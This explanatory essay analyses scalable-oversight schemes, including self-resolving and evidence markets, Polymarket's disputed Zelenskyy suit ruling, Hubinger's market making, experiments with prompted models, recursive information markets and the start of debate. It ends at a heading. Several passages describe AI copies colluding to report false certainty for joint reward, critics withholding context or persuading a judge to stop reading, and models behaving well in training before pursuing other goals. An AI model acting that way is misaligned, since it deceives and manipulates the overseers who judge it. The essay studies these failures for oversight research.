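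The last trader's report is a sensible stand-in for the outcome because that trader has seen every earlier report. Random stopping gives them a reason to be honest, since nobody knows while reporting whether the market is about to end. To score about *T* traders, the organiser sets α to 1/(*T* + *k*). With *T* = 100 and *k* = 52, the market runs for 152 reports on average, but it has a 29% chance of stopping within the first 52, in which case every trader gets the flat fee and none is scored.

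### The pull towards false certainty

The flat fee is there because traders can influence the report that determines their pay. Suppose the price is 0.5 and a trader's evidence supports 0.7. If she says 0.7, and those who follow have little to add, the last report is also 0.7. She earns

0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.08.

If she pretends to have stronger evidence and says 0.9, the others may believe her and the last report may be 0.9. She then earns

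0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

She gets more than four times as much for misleading everyone, because the formula pays more for agreement near 0 or 1 than for agreement in the middle. A trader can even do better by reporting the opposite of what her evidence suggests. In an example from the paper, a trader's evidence puts a claim at 0.49, and the only person after her knows almost nothing. On the plain logarithmic score, where the maximum is 0, she scores −0.69 if she reports honestly and about −0.06 if she claims 0.99.

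Hiding her report from the reference agent would remove this temptation but create another. In the earlier example of two engineers who studied different towns, an engineer with a positive study has a credence of 0.40. She expects the other engineer to be at 0.40 or 0.07 with equal probability, an average of 0.23. If the organiser scores her against the other engineer's credence, she does best by reporting 0.23 instead of her own 0.40. The same problem affects two separate markets that serve as each other's reference, a design the paper considers but does not prefer.

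The paper's solution is to put many informed traders between each scored trader and the reference agent. If those traders bring enough evidence of their own, the last report will be close to 1 if the claim is true and close to 0 if it is false, whatever she said. For a trader with a credence of 0.7, the expected payments are then quite different:

| | She says 0.7 | She says 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
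| The last report repeats her number | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| The last report matches the truth | 0.08 | −0.07 |

### How many traders this takes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on the distortion, which is the gap between a trader's credence and the last report she expects after choosing what to say. If the reference agent has *k* independent pieces of evidence that she lacks, the distortion is at most

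¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)*ᵏ*.

η is the lowest probability that any possible finding may have, whether the claim is true or false. If η is positive, no single finding can settle the question. δ is the minimum informativeness of a trader's evidence, where zero means the evidence would look the same whether the claim was true or false. For a positive-or-negative finding that is equally reliable in both cases, δ = 0.1 means the finding is correct about 72% of the time.

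With η and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 2.22 × 0.9*ᵏ*. This gives 0.0103 for 51 pieces of evidence and 0.0093 for 52, so the organiser needs 52 to keep the distortion below 0.01. With weaker evidence, at δ = 0.01, the organiser needs 538 pieces. That value of δ corresponds to findings that are right about 57% of the time. These are worst-case figures, and fewer traders may be enough in practice. Even so, there are probably few policy questions on which 52 people hold separate evidence of the quality that δ = 0.1 represents.

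Even when the distortion is small, a trader may still gain from a small lie. A second formula gives the number of pieces of evidence at which honesty is strictly best. The number is higher when her possible findings are more similar, because the penalty for a slight exaggeration is then small. With η still at 0.1, it is 43 for the simple finding that is right 72% of the time, and 98 if two of her possible findings differ in strength by only about 10%.

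With enough traders in between, honest reporting is an equilibrium in which everyone also believes the earlier reports. The proof assumes that:

- traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and all of them know this about one another;
- they start from a common prior;
- each possible finding leads to a different credence, so later traders can work out from a report what its author found;
- their evidence is independent given the truth;
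- no trader's evidence is too strong or too weak, as η and δ require.

The common prior and the independence assumption seem the hardest to satisfy. The paper reports no experiment and calls empirical tests the most important next step.

Dishonest equilibria remain, but the payment formula makes it less attractive than in peer prediction for everybody to repeat the same number. Every trader after the first would earn zero, because none would improve on the previous report. It would be a mistake to pay people sooner by scoring each trader against whoever comes *k* places later. When *k* is even, traders could alternate between 0 and 1, so that each one contradicts the previous trader and agrees perfectly with the one they are scored against. The organiser would then owe all of them an infinite amount.

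### Independence when there is no truth, or only one model

Evidence is independent given the truth if, once you know whether the claim is true, learning what one trader found doesn't help you predict what another found. This is roughly right for engineers who study different towns, but not if they all read the same handbook. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need the same assumption to guarantee honesty. But in an ordinary market, everyone who relied on a bad handbook loses money when the outcome arrives. In a self-resolving market they may not, because the last trader's forecast settles the market, and that trader has probably read the handbook too.

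The payment formula doesn't use the true answer. The proof holds for any hidden yes-or-no fact that explains why the traders' evidence agrees, and the handbook's verdict could be such a fact. For the AGI question, it might be whether most specialists use "AGI" broadly enough to cover the system. Traders who had each talked to different specialists could have independent evidence about that, and the price would then give useful information about how people use the term. If there is no such fact, the market still produces a final number and pays traders for predicting it.

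The assumption also fails when the traders are copies of one AI model. Suppose many copies read the same favourable study, of a kind that is right 72% of the time. If each copy treats the earlier reports as separate evidence, the price rises from 0.5 to 0.72, then to 0.87, and reaches 0.99 after five copies, even though there is only one study. If the copies instead know that they share their evidence, the later ones have nothing to add, and the first is in the same position as the trader who could earn 0.37 by exaggerating. An overseer can give each copy a different study, but the copies will still tend to misread studies in the same way.

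Training could make this worse. If a developer rewards the copies for their joint earnings, they do best when the first reports near-certainty and the rest repeat it. Together they earn almost 0.69, while an honest group whose evidence supports a probability of only 0.7 earns about 0.08.

### Evidence markets

Hossain and colleagues want settlement to depend on something outsiders can inspect. In their evidence market, traders may submit a probability, a piece of evidence or both. In their main example, the question is which of several AI models is best at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it counts in favour of every model that answers correctly. They also suggest using such markets to estimate how effective policies are.

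The market closes when it has accepted *K* pieces of evidence. Let θ*ᵢ* be the share of them that supports option *i*. The organiser then draws the winner by lottery, in which option *i* has the probability

exp(θ*ᵢ*/τ) / Σ exp(θ*ⱼ*/τ).

The temperature τ controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the draw nearly always picks the best-supported option, and at a high one all options are almost equally likely.

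The lottery limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence. Someone who has bet on model A might otherwise keep quiet about the questions that A gets wrong. The paper proves that a trader with *m* pieces of evidence can, by withholding any of it, shift the lottery probabilities by a total of at most *m*/(τ*K*) across all the options. The organiser can make the gain from withholding as small as they like by raising the temperature, so the paper calls honesty approximately optimal.

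The price of this guarantee is high. Suppose there are two models, 100 test questions, and a trader who holds ten of them:

| Temperature | Most the trader can shift A's chance | A's chance if it gets 80 right and B gets 60 | A's chance if it gets all right and B gets none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.525 |

At a temperature of 10, both the trader and the evidence have almost no influence. A trader who correctly moves the price from 0.5 to 0.525 can expect to earn only about 0.001, which is hardly any reward for getting the probability right. Hossain and colleagues accept that the settlement becomes less sharp, but answer that the organiser can ignore the lottery and look at the evidence directly, for example by checking which model got the most questions right. The market is then useful mainly as a way of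 collecting that evidence.

Traders earn money for evidence because β falls as good evidence accumulates. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a smaller β means a smaller penalty. If a trader leaves the price at 0.5 and her evidence lowers β from 1 to 0.9, she earns 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.07 whichever option wins. At a price of 0.9, the same reduction in β earns her 0.03 on average, so traders earn the most for evidence when the market is most uncertain.

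The proof covers traders who withhold evidence, but not traders who search for evidence that suits their bets, because it assumes that traders already have their evidence without having to work or pay for it. Someone who has bet on model A could write dozens of fair questions of the type that A is good at. The settlement rule also gives every accepted piece of evidence the same weight, so in a market on free buses, eight small surveys would outweigh two careful studies.

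In the paper's design, an AI judge decides which evidence counts. It rejects evidence that is irrelevant, wrong or a duplicate, and gives its reasons. Traders can then stake money to bid for the right to challenge the decision, and the winning bidder writes a counterargument. The same judge reconsiders after reading the whole exchange. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward, and otherwise loses the stake. The paper rejects peer prediction for this purpose because the people checking the evidence may have bets of their own.

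Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a central point of failure, and expect better models to make fewer errors. AI oversight has a deeper problem, since settlement depends on the kind of judgement the overseer wanted to check. Appeals don't help much against a consistent bias, because a challenger who is sure the judge is wrong but expects an appeal to fail has no reason to stake anything. The paper is purely theoretical, and Hossain and colleagues describe making the verification safe for a real-money market as a substantial open problem.

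### Questions that a panel can settle

Forecasters who want a definite answer to a vague question often ask what a named group of people will say. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the panel's estimates of the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists.

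The institute also defined AGI more strictly. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of happening, with a median year of 2050 if it does.

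With this wording, a survey of the panel can settle the question at any time. The definition removes much of the vagueness, and the vote settles the rest, such as what counts as an economically useful task. But the 80% is a credence about a vote. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that such a system will exist before 2100, and thinks the panel would recognise it with probability 0.85 if it existed and wrongly announce it with probability 0.05 if it didn't. Her answer should be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.77. Someone less sure about the technology but more trusting of the panel could give the same answer.

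Readers can easily mistake a forecast of how a panel will answer for a probability of the event itself, as an earlier LEAP question shows. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from 2025, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. It then reported the answers as if they were probabilities of each scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal also criticised how the institute interpreted its results. The institute then changed its wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

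A forecast of 23% can mean at least two things here. One forecaster may think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panelist will recognise it. Another may be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, so the 23% is a share of the panel rather than a probability of rapid progress.

### The Zelenskyy suit market

Real-money markets face the same problem with much more at stake. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), which covers 2.37 million Polymarket markets up to September 2026, describes how they settle. Each market has a written rule. Once the outcome seems clear, someone proposes an answer through a system called UMA, and anyone can dispute it within a set period. If someone does, the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote.

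*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that participants dispute only about 1.5% of the answers proposed through UMA. In a dispute, token holders submit sealed votes and then reveal them, which takes two to four days. Voters lose some of their tokens if the system counts their answer as incorrect. The system has no answer key besides the vote, so "incorrect" can only mean that they voted against the winning side, which makes the vote a form of output agreement.

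On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" In late June, the Ukrainian president went to a NATO summit in what 404 Media describes as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* notes that the BBC and Reuters called the outfit a suit, and that UMA had ruled in May that a similar one was not.

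The market first resolved to "Yes", according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, but the answer changed to "No" after nine days and several disputes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, a third-party account, reports that 93.25% of the vote in the 4 July dispute went to "No Suit", 5.44% to "Yes" and 0.02% to "Unknown / 50-50", which was arguably a fair description of a borderline outfit. The final ruling came on 8 July.

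Traders had by then exchanged $242 million, and The Defiant reports that more than 57% of it (about $138 million) changed hands in the last six days, after the market should have settled. The photographs were public and nothing Zelenskyy wore in those days could affect the answer, so only the ruling was still uncertain. "Yes" shares never rose above 20 cents near the end, and CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* reports that they were at 2 cents on the day of the final review. Polymarket Guide attributes the low price to the earlier rulings, which experienced traders expected UMA to follow.

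A price of 2 cents therefore didn't mean that traders were 98% sure the outfit wasn't a suit. A trader might be 80% sure that it was a suit but see only a 5% chance of a "Yes" ruling. To her, a "Yes" share is worth 5 cents. If the price is 20 cents, she should sell, which pushes the price further from her 80% estimate.

### When traders bet on the ruling

Traders in any market that someone has to settle are forecasting the ruling, but this usually makes no difference. In a market on who will win a football match, the ruling almost always follows the result, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. The two forecasts can differ when the ruling depends on how people read the question. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title, but Polymarket's format allowed only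 one "True" outcome. A trader who had correctly foreseen a shared title would still have had to guess which player would be ruled the winner.

Other disputes concerned plainer facts. Tim Craig reported for DL News that a $7 million market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved to "Yes" in March 2025, although the countries had no official agreement. CryptoSlate describes a $217,000 baseball market that settled in favour of the Dodgers after they lost 18–1.

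UMA's defenders say that token holders have a strong incentive to follow the rules, because they profit from the system's long-run health. The designers also aim to make taking over the vote cost more than anyone could gain from it. But *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* notes that large token holders have enough votes to influence rulings. If token holders can also trade in the markets they judge, they have the conflict of interest that led Hossain and colleagues to reject peer prediction for checking evidence. Researchers have started to test whether language models could make some of these rulings, for instance in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), but traders would then be forecasting the models' rulings.

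The low rate of disputes offers little reassurance about AI oversight, because most markets are about things like scores and election results. Questions such as whether a system is AGI, or which friend was in the wrong, are much more like the suit market. A self-resolving market on the suit might well have ended near the same price, because every trader could have used the May ruling to predict what later traders would say.

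Forecasting a ruling can still be useful if the overseer trusts the people who make it. Suppose a careful panel can judge only one dispute in a hundred. The overseer could have AI models forecast the panel's verdict on every dispute, send a random one percent to the panel, and score the models on those. These checks would give the models an incentive to forecast honestly each time. The overseer would then have estimates of the panel's verdicts on the rest without the panel having to judge them, though the estimates would include any prejudice the panel has.

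The organiser can also choose what the shares pay. If a "yes" share pays $1 whenever most of the panel says yes, and traders are sure the panel will split 51 to 49 for yes, the price will be near $1, which looks like certainty about the question. If the share instead pays the fraction of the panel that says yes, the price will be near 51 cents. This reflects the disagreement better, but as with the LEAP forecast of 23%, the price alone doesn't show whether traders expect a divided panel or a unanimous one whose verdict they can't predict. The overseer could run both versions to tell these apart. The prices would be near $1 and 51 cents for the divided panel, and about 50 cents in both markets for the unanimous one.

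## Market making between a model and a critic

A self-resolving market may need dozens of traders with separate evidence, which copies of one AI model can't supply. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a scheme that needs only two models and a human judge. One model, the predictor, predicts what the judge will think at the end of the discussion. The other, the critic, looks for arguments that will change the prediction. When the critic's arguments no longer change it, the predictor's probability is the answer.

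### The procedure

For a yes/no question, training repeats these steps:

1. The predictor reads the question and all the arguments so far, and states a probability *pₜ* that the judge will answer yes.
2. The critic, which can query the predictor, adds an argument.
3. The predictor reads the argument and states a new probability, *pₜ₊₁*.
4. The critic and the predictor continue until the probability stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
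5. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final credence, *r*.

The critic's reward for an argument is the distance it moved the prediction, |*pₜ₊₁* − *pₜ*|. The predictor's penalty at each step is

−*r* log *pₜ* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *pₜ*).

This is the logarithmic score with the judge's final credence in place of the outcome. For the question about free buses, an early training run might look like this, with the judge ending at 0.4:

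| Critic's latest argument | Prediction | Critic's reward | Predictor's penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0.5 | | 0.69 |
| Traffic fell by 7–9% in three towns with free buses | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| All three towns also doubled their parking charges that year | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| In one town, most of the fall came before the new charges | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

A well-trained predictor would give 0.4 from the start. The figures from the three towns wouldn't change its estimate, because that estimate would already account for the parking charges coming up later. The developer therefore keeps the predictor after training and discards the critic.

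The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event they bet on. Suppose a "yes" share costs 50 cents and a trader with $100 can raise the probability of "yes" to 0.8. They buy 200 shares, which are then worth $160 on average. If they could raise the probability only to 0.6, the shares would be worth $120. The further the trader can move the probability from the current price, the more they earn, so a price at which no trader can profit already reflects everything traders could do. In Hubinger's scheme, the traders' actions are arguments and the event is the judge's final opinion.

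The scheme also extends to open-ended questions, for which the predictor gives a probability distribution over the answers the judge might write. The critic's reward measures how badly the old distribution predicts the new one.

### Intended advantages

Hubinger notes that the idea resembles an older one by Katja Grace, who suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because the liar could earn more by releasing information in tiny pieces. Hubinger's answer is to make both models myopic, so that each optimizes only for the reward at the current step. A myopic critic should present at once everything that pushes the prediction in its chosen direction, but it still has no incentive to give a balanced picture. In the table, the critic earned 0.3 by giving only the traffic figures, whereas giving all three arguments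 would have moved the prediction by only 0.1.

Myopia is also meant to prevent a more serious problem, which is that a model with long-term goals might behave well in training so that people deploy it, and then pursue something else. A model that cares only about the current step has no reason to do this. In debate, where two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, the debaters have to plan over several turns but should not care about anything beyond the debate. Hubinger suspects that it is easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than to detect where its planning stops. In the proposal, the judge estimates, with the predictor's help, the probability that each model isn't myopic, and training penalises the model accordingly. This means the predictor would partly be checking itself.

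Hubinger expects two further benefits. The critic can raise any convincing argument, while a debate covers only the best arguments for two positions. Later versions of the critic can also question earlier ones. If a lie moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, the next critic can earn 0.4 by exposing the lie and bringing the prediction back to 0.5. Over time, the predictor should learn that lies get exposed and stop reacting to them.

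### What a stable answer means

The procedure never uses the true answer, so a stable prediction of 0.4 means only that the predictor expects the judge to end up at 0.4 whatever the critic adds. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, the opinion the judge would hold after hearing every argument.

That opinion can be wrong. Hubinger accepts that a false argument may be more convincing than any true one, even to a judge who has heard all the replies. The answer will also be stable if the judge ignores arguments. One commenter on the post imagines a critic whose first message persuades the judge to take an extreme view and stop reading, so the prediction is stable because later messages have no effect.

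Another commenter asks what would happen with a question that takes far longer to think through than any in training, and compares it to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If the discussion stops after a fixed number of rounds, the answer may depend mostly on the judge's background and psychology. Hubinger would stop only when the predictions converge, but says nobody yet knows how a trained predictor would handle questions on which predictions converge more slowly than they did in training.

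A stable answer about the free buses could be useful. A judge who has considered the evidence from other towns and the objections to it is probably better informed than one who hasn't. A stable 0.4 may mean that the available evidence can't remove the remaining doubt.

On the AGI question, the critic's best move may be to propose a definition. If the judge gives 0.95 under one definition and 0.1 under another, the critic scores 0.85 for each switch between them. The prediction becomes stable once the predictor knows which definition the judge will settle on, and it then reflects the judge as much as the system. In the cottage quarrel, a judge who is strict about promises and one who is lenient could both reach stable verdicts and still disagree. An overseer could run the scheme with several judges to see how much the answer depends on who is judging.

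### Answers that never settle

There may also be no stable answer. In comments on Hubinger's post, Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment research, gives an example with coins. A judge wants to know how many coins in a large set landed heads but can look at only one at a time. The two models can see all of them. The judge estimates the total by adding the heads seen so far to half the number of unseen coins.

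Suppose 60 of 100 coins are heads, and the critic reveals ten at random. The judge will see six heads on average and assume that half of the 90 hidden coins are heads. The predictor is predicting the judge's estimate, so it should start at 6 + 45 = 51, not 60. If the first coin is a head, the prediction rises to about 51.4, and if it is a tail, it falls to about 50.5. Every coin moves the prediction, so the critic keeps earning rewards.

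With enough rounds to reveal every coin, the predictor could say 60 at once and be right about the judge's final answer too. But the critic would then earn nothing. Shah argues that the critic could do better by revealing coins only some of the time, so that the predictor can't tell what the judge's final answer will be.

Hubinger replied that such a critic isn't myopic in the intended sense. A myopic critic should take the predictor as it is and ignore how the predictor has adapted to the critic's behavior. Shah asked how to train a critic to do this. Hubinger suggested training methods that reward single steps, combined with the checks for myopia, but said it was unknown whether these would work. Shah guessed that the scheme wouldn't converge to the truth even with unlimited data, and neither reported an experiment.

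Hubinger's reply removes the critic's incentive to be unpredictable but doesn't give it an incentive to be informative. If the predictor always outputs 60, the critic's reward is zero whether it reveals every coin or none. If it reveals none, the judge ends up at 50, and 60 is no longer a good prediction.

More generally, Shah argues that no fixed answer is stable if the critic can always find something that would change the judge's mind. For example, suppose the judge has to estimate the sum of 100 numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000. The critic presents two of the largest numbers, 20 and 30, claims to have picked them at random, and concludes that the sum is about 2,500. Hubinger answers that a later argument can expose the trick, so the predictor will learn not to react to it. Shah objects that this works only if the discussion is long enough to include that later argument.

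### How hard a question the scheme can settle

Shah also argues that, for a discussion of the same length, debate can handle harder problems than market making. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. If two debaters disagree about the total, they must disagree about the sum of at least one half of the list. They can keep halving the disputed part until, after ten halvings, they reach a single number that the judge can check. In market making, the judge would have to follow all 1,023 additions, because the judge has no reason to trust the critic's claim about half of the list.

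Hubinger's solution is to let the critic cite the predictor's answers to other questions. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument:

- the sum of a list with one number is that number;
- the sum of a longer list is *z*, because the predictor gives *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

If the predictor gets a one-number list wrong, the critic can show the right answer and earn a reward. So a predictor that leaves the critic no way to earn a reward must get all one-number lists right. It must also get two-number lists right, because the critic could correct any mistake by citing the answers for the two halves. The same reasoning extends to lists of any length, and the judge never checks more than one addition.

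Computer scientists group problems into complexity classes by the time or memory needed to solve them. Hubinger's follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, lists the hardest class each scheme has been proven to reach so far. Each class in the table includes the ones above it.

| Scheme | Class | Problems in the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with moderate memory, however long it takes |
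| Market making | EXP | Solvable in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Solutions can be checked in exponential time |
| Market making with pointers | R | Any yes/no problem that some algorithm can always settle |

Pointers let the judge refer to texts that are too long to read in full. These results assume that the models achieve the best possible score and that the judge is an error-free program that can consult the predictor, so they don't show which scheme would work better with real models and human judges.

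Shah mainly objects that the judge has to trust the predictor on questions the judge can't check. Wrong answers can support each other. If the predictor's answer is that 2 + 5 = 8, the critic can cite this to show that 8 − 5 = 2, and then cite 8 − 5 = 2 to show that 2 + 5 = 8. Hubinger thinks the judge could in principle insist that every claim rest on simpler ones. Shah doubts that people could do this in practice, but concedes that the problem may be unimportant, because there are usually many ways to argue for the truth and they are unlikely to fail in the same way. He thinks debate has an advantage because an opponent can point out a short circular argument when the whole chain is visible.

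The AGI question and the quarrel are harder than arithmetic in this respect, because it isn't clear what the simpler questions would be. A critic might argue that the friend was wrong to keep the deposit because it belonged to the dog owner, and cite the high probability the predictor gives to that claim. But that probability may depend on whether the dog owner had a good enough excuse for cancelling, which is what the judge was trying to decide.

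### A test with prompted models

In 2024, Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version that showed that existing models could play the two roles, but it didn't include the training. Gho and colleagues then tested a version on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. (They credit Hubinger's post to Holmes by mistake.)

In their version, the same model plays both roles. The market maker gives a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then writes one sentence to raise or lower that probability as much as possible, and is told not to make up information. The market maker answers again, and the exchange repeats until there have been ten answers or the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other. Predictions of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as settled, even though the answer has changed from "no" to "yes". Since the rule needs only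 three probabilities, the process can end after two arguments.

Hubinger's proposal involves training the models, but Gho and colleagues only prompted them, so the trader received no reward for moving the probability. The market maker was also asked about the question itself rather than about a judge's opinion, and the experiment had no human or other separate judge. The experiment therefore tests whether a model improves its answers when a copy of itself criticises them.

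The table shows the average change in accuracy between the first answer and the last, in percentage points.

| Question set | GPT (5 models) | Qwen (7 models) | Llama (4 models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday moral dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general reasoning) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
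| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The paper gives −1.0 for the GPT models on the justice questions, but that is the average without GPT-4.1 nano, which improved.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the changes for the other three Llama models ranged from −0.6 to +2.6 points. Gho and colleagues suggest that Qwen did well because its developers trained it to reason step by step. But OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are also reasoning models, got worse in eight of their ten results.

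The paper also reports that medium-sized models gain the most, because small ones reason too poorly and large ones have less room to improve. This roughly fits the Qwen family, where the 8-billion-parameter model gained 11 to 18 points on every set. It doesn't fit Llama on TruthfulQA or the GPT-4.1 models, the smallest of which gained the most on all five sets.

Even the gains may not come from the trader's arguments. The market maker gets several attempts at each question, and the paper compares the last attempt only with the first. Asking the model to reconsider without any criticism, or taking a majority vote over several answers, would have been a fairer comparison. The paper also gives no margins of error, which matters because many of the changes are only a point or two.

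### What accuracy means on moral dilemmas

Scruples is the dataset closest to the cottage quarrel. Its answer key records how a crowd judged each dilemma. Thirteen of the 16 models agreed with the key more often after the exchange than before, and the largest Qwen model's agreement rose by 13 points.

An increase could mean that the arguments drew the model's attention to facts it had missed or that they moved it towards conventional opinion, and a crowd verdict can't show which.

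Gho and colleagues score only whether the final answer is right, so the results don't show whether the probabilities are any good. Suppose 60% of people blame the dog owner. A model that ends at 0.6 and one that ends at 0.99 get the same credit, although only the first matches that split. Comparing the final probabilities with the crowd's split would have been more informative about unclear questions.

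### The claimed advantage over debate

Gho and colleagues say that market making was consistently more accurate than debate, by up to 8%. They give no table for this comparison and don't describe how they ran the debates. Their conclusion is weaker. There they describe market making's accuracy as "equivalent or superior" and say debate sometimes produced larger gains.

If debate produced a larger gain but ended with lower accuracy, it must have started lower. For example, debate might have gone from 60% to 68% while market making went from 70% to 75%. The difference in starting accuracy could come from the prompts used for the first answers, so without more detail, the comparison is weak evidence that market making is better.

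### When withholding context pays

Hubinger's critic can earn reward by presenting only some of the relevant information, and it keeps that reward even if a later argument supplies the rest. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) analyse this problem as it arises in selling information and in training models on human ratings.

In the paper's example, a buyer gives an event a probability of 0.1. One piece of information raises this to 0.4, but a second piece provides context that lowers it to 0.2. A seller who knows both can reveal just the first or both together. The buyer pays according to how much the information seems to have improved her expected logarithmic score. The paper compares log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 with log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69, which are the buyer's gains in score if the event happens. The paper's definition also requires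 accounting for the chance that it doesn't, which gives 0.31 and 0.04. Either way, the seller earns more by withholding the context.

The buyer is then worse off than if she had bought nothing. Given everything the seller knows, the right probability is 0.2, and moving from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers her expected score by 0.05. Letting her inspect the information before paying doesn't help, because nothing in the first piece reveals what is missing.

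For training AI models, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose delaying the evaluation. Copies of a model take turns adding information until none of them expects to gain by adding more. The evaluator then uses everything she has learned to judge how much each contribution improved her decision, minus its cost. In the example, with no costs, the rewards are:

| Contribution | Judged immediately | Judged at the end |
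| --- | --- | --- |
| First model reveals only the first piece | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Second model then adds the context | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| First model reveals both pieces | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A model that expects another copy to add the context now does better by revealing both pieces itself. For probabilities, the reward has the same formula as the payment in the self-resolving market, with the evaluator's final credence replacing the last trader's report. Unlike Hubinger's scheme, it rewards improvement instead of movement.

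The paper proves that in equilibrium the first copy of the model gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. The proof assumes that all the copies have the same information and that the evaluator updates her beliefs perfectly. In this framework a model can choose what to reveal but can't directly plant a false belief, because the evaluator updates on the fact that the model made a claim and doesn't assume the claim is true.

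The paper describes a different remedy for markets in which sellers already have the information. The buyer sends an AI agent to inspect the offers, and the agent can buy further information to judge them. A second agent can do the same for the offers of further information, and so on to a fixed depth. The buyer needs to see everything the agents bought. Suppose one seller says that legumes are toxic, another says that rice is unhealthy, and a third says that boiling makes legumes safe. If the agents use the advice about boiling only to choose between the other two offers and don't pass it on, the buyer will eat rice even though boiled legumes would be better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such a market but report no experiments with it or with the training scheme.

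Hossain and colleagues avoid part of the problem in their evidence market by assuming that adding evidence never lowers the measured quality of the collection. Including the context therefore doesn't reduce a trader's payment for evidence, but the trader may still want to hide the context to protect a bet.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that their training scheme can suppress the truth when defending it takes a lot of resources. Suppose a model has easily obtained information showing that the evaluator should change her decision, which would gain her 1 unit. Another model can easily produce a misleading objection that would take 100 units of resources to answer. The first model does better by staying silent, so the evaluator keeps the worse option. The authors hope to prove that her loss can never exceed the resources needed to defend the right answer, but they haven't done so. Shah's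 objection about the length of the discussion is similar, since in both cases a short misleading argument wins because the full reply is too long or takes too many resources.

Their target is what the evaluator would decide if she knew everything the AI knows. This makes sense for the question about free buses, where she mainly lacks information. In the quarrel, she might know all the facts and still be unsure how far a sick dog excuses someone's behaviour. An argument could then change her values as well as her beliefs, but the theory assumes that her values are fixed. If they change, her final judgement of which arguments helped may depend on which ones she heard.

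## Debate before a judge

In market making, one critic chooses which arguments the judge hears, and nobody is assigned to defend the other side. Debate assigns a second model to do this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. A developer trains both models to win, and one model's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can use the opening answers and skip the debate.

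Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins, and the judge decides without hearing about other considerations, such as which place has nicer beaches. The full case for Bali would include every point and every reply to it, which may be too much to read. Irving and colleagues argue that a single line of argument is evidence about the full case, because each side had a reason to choose its strongest reply at every turn.

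### When neither side is lying

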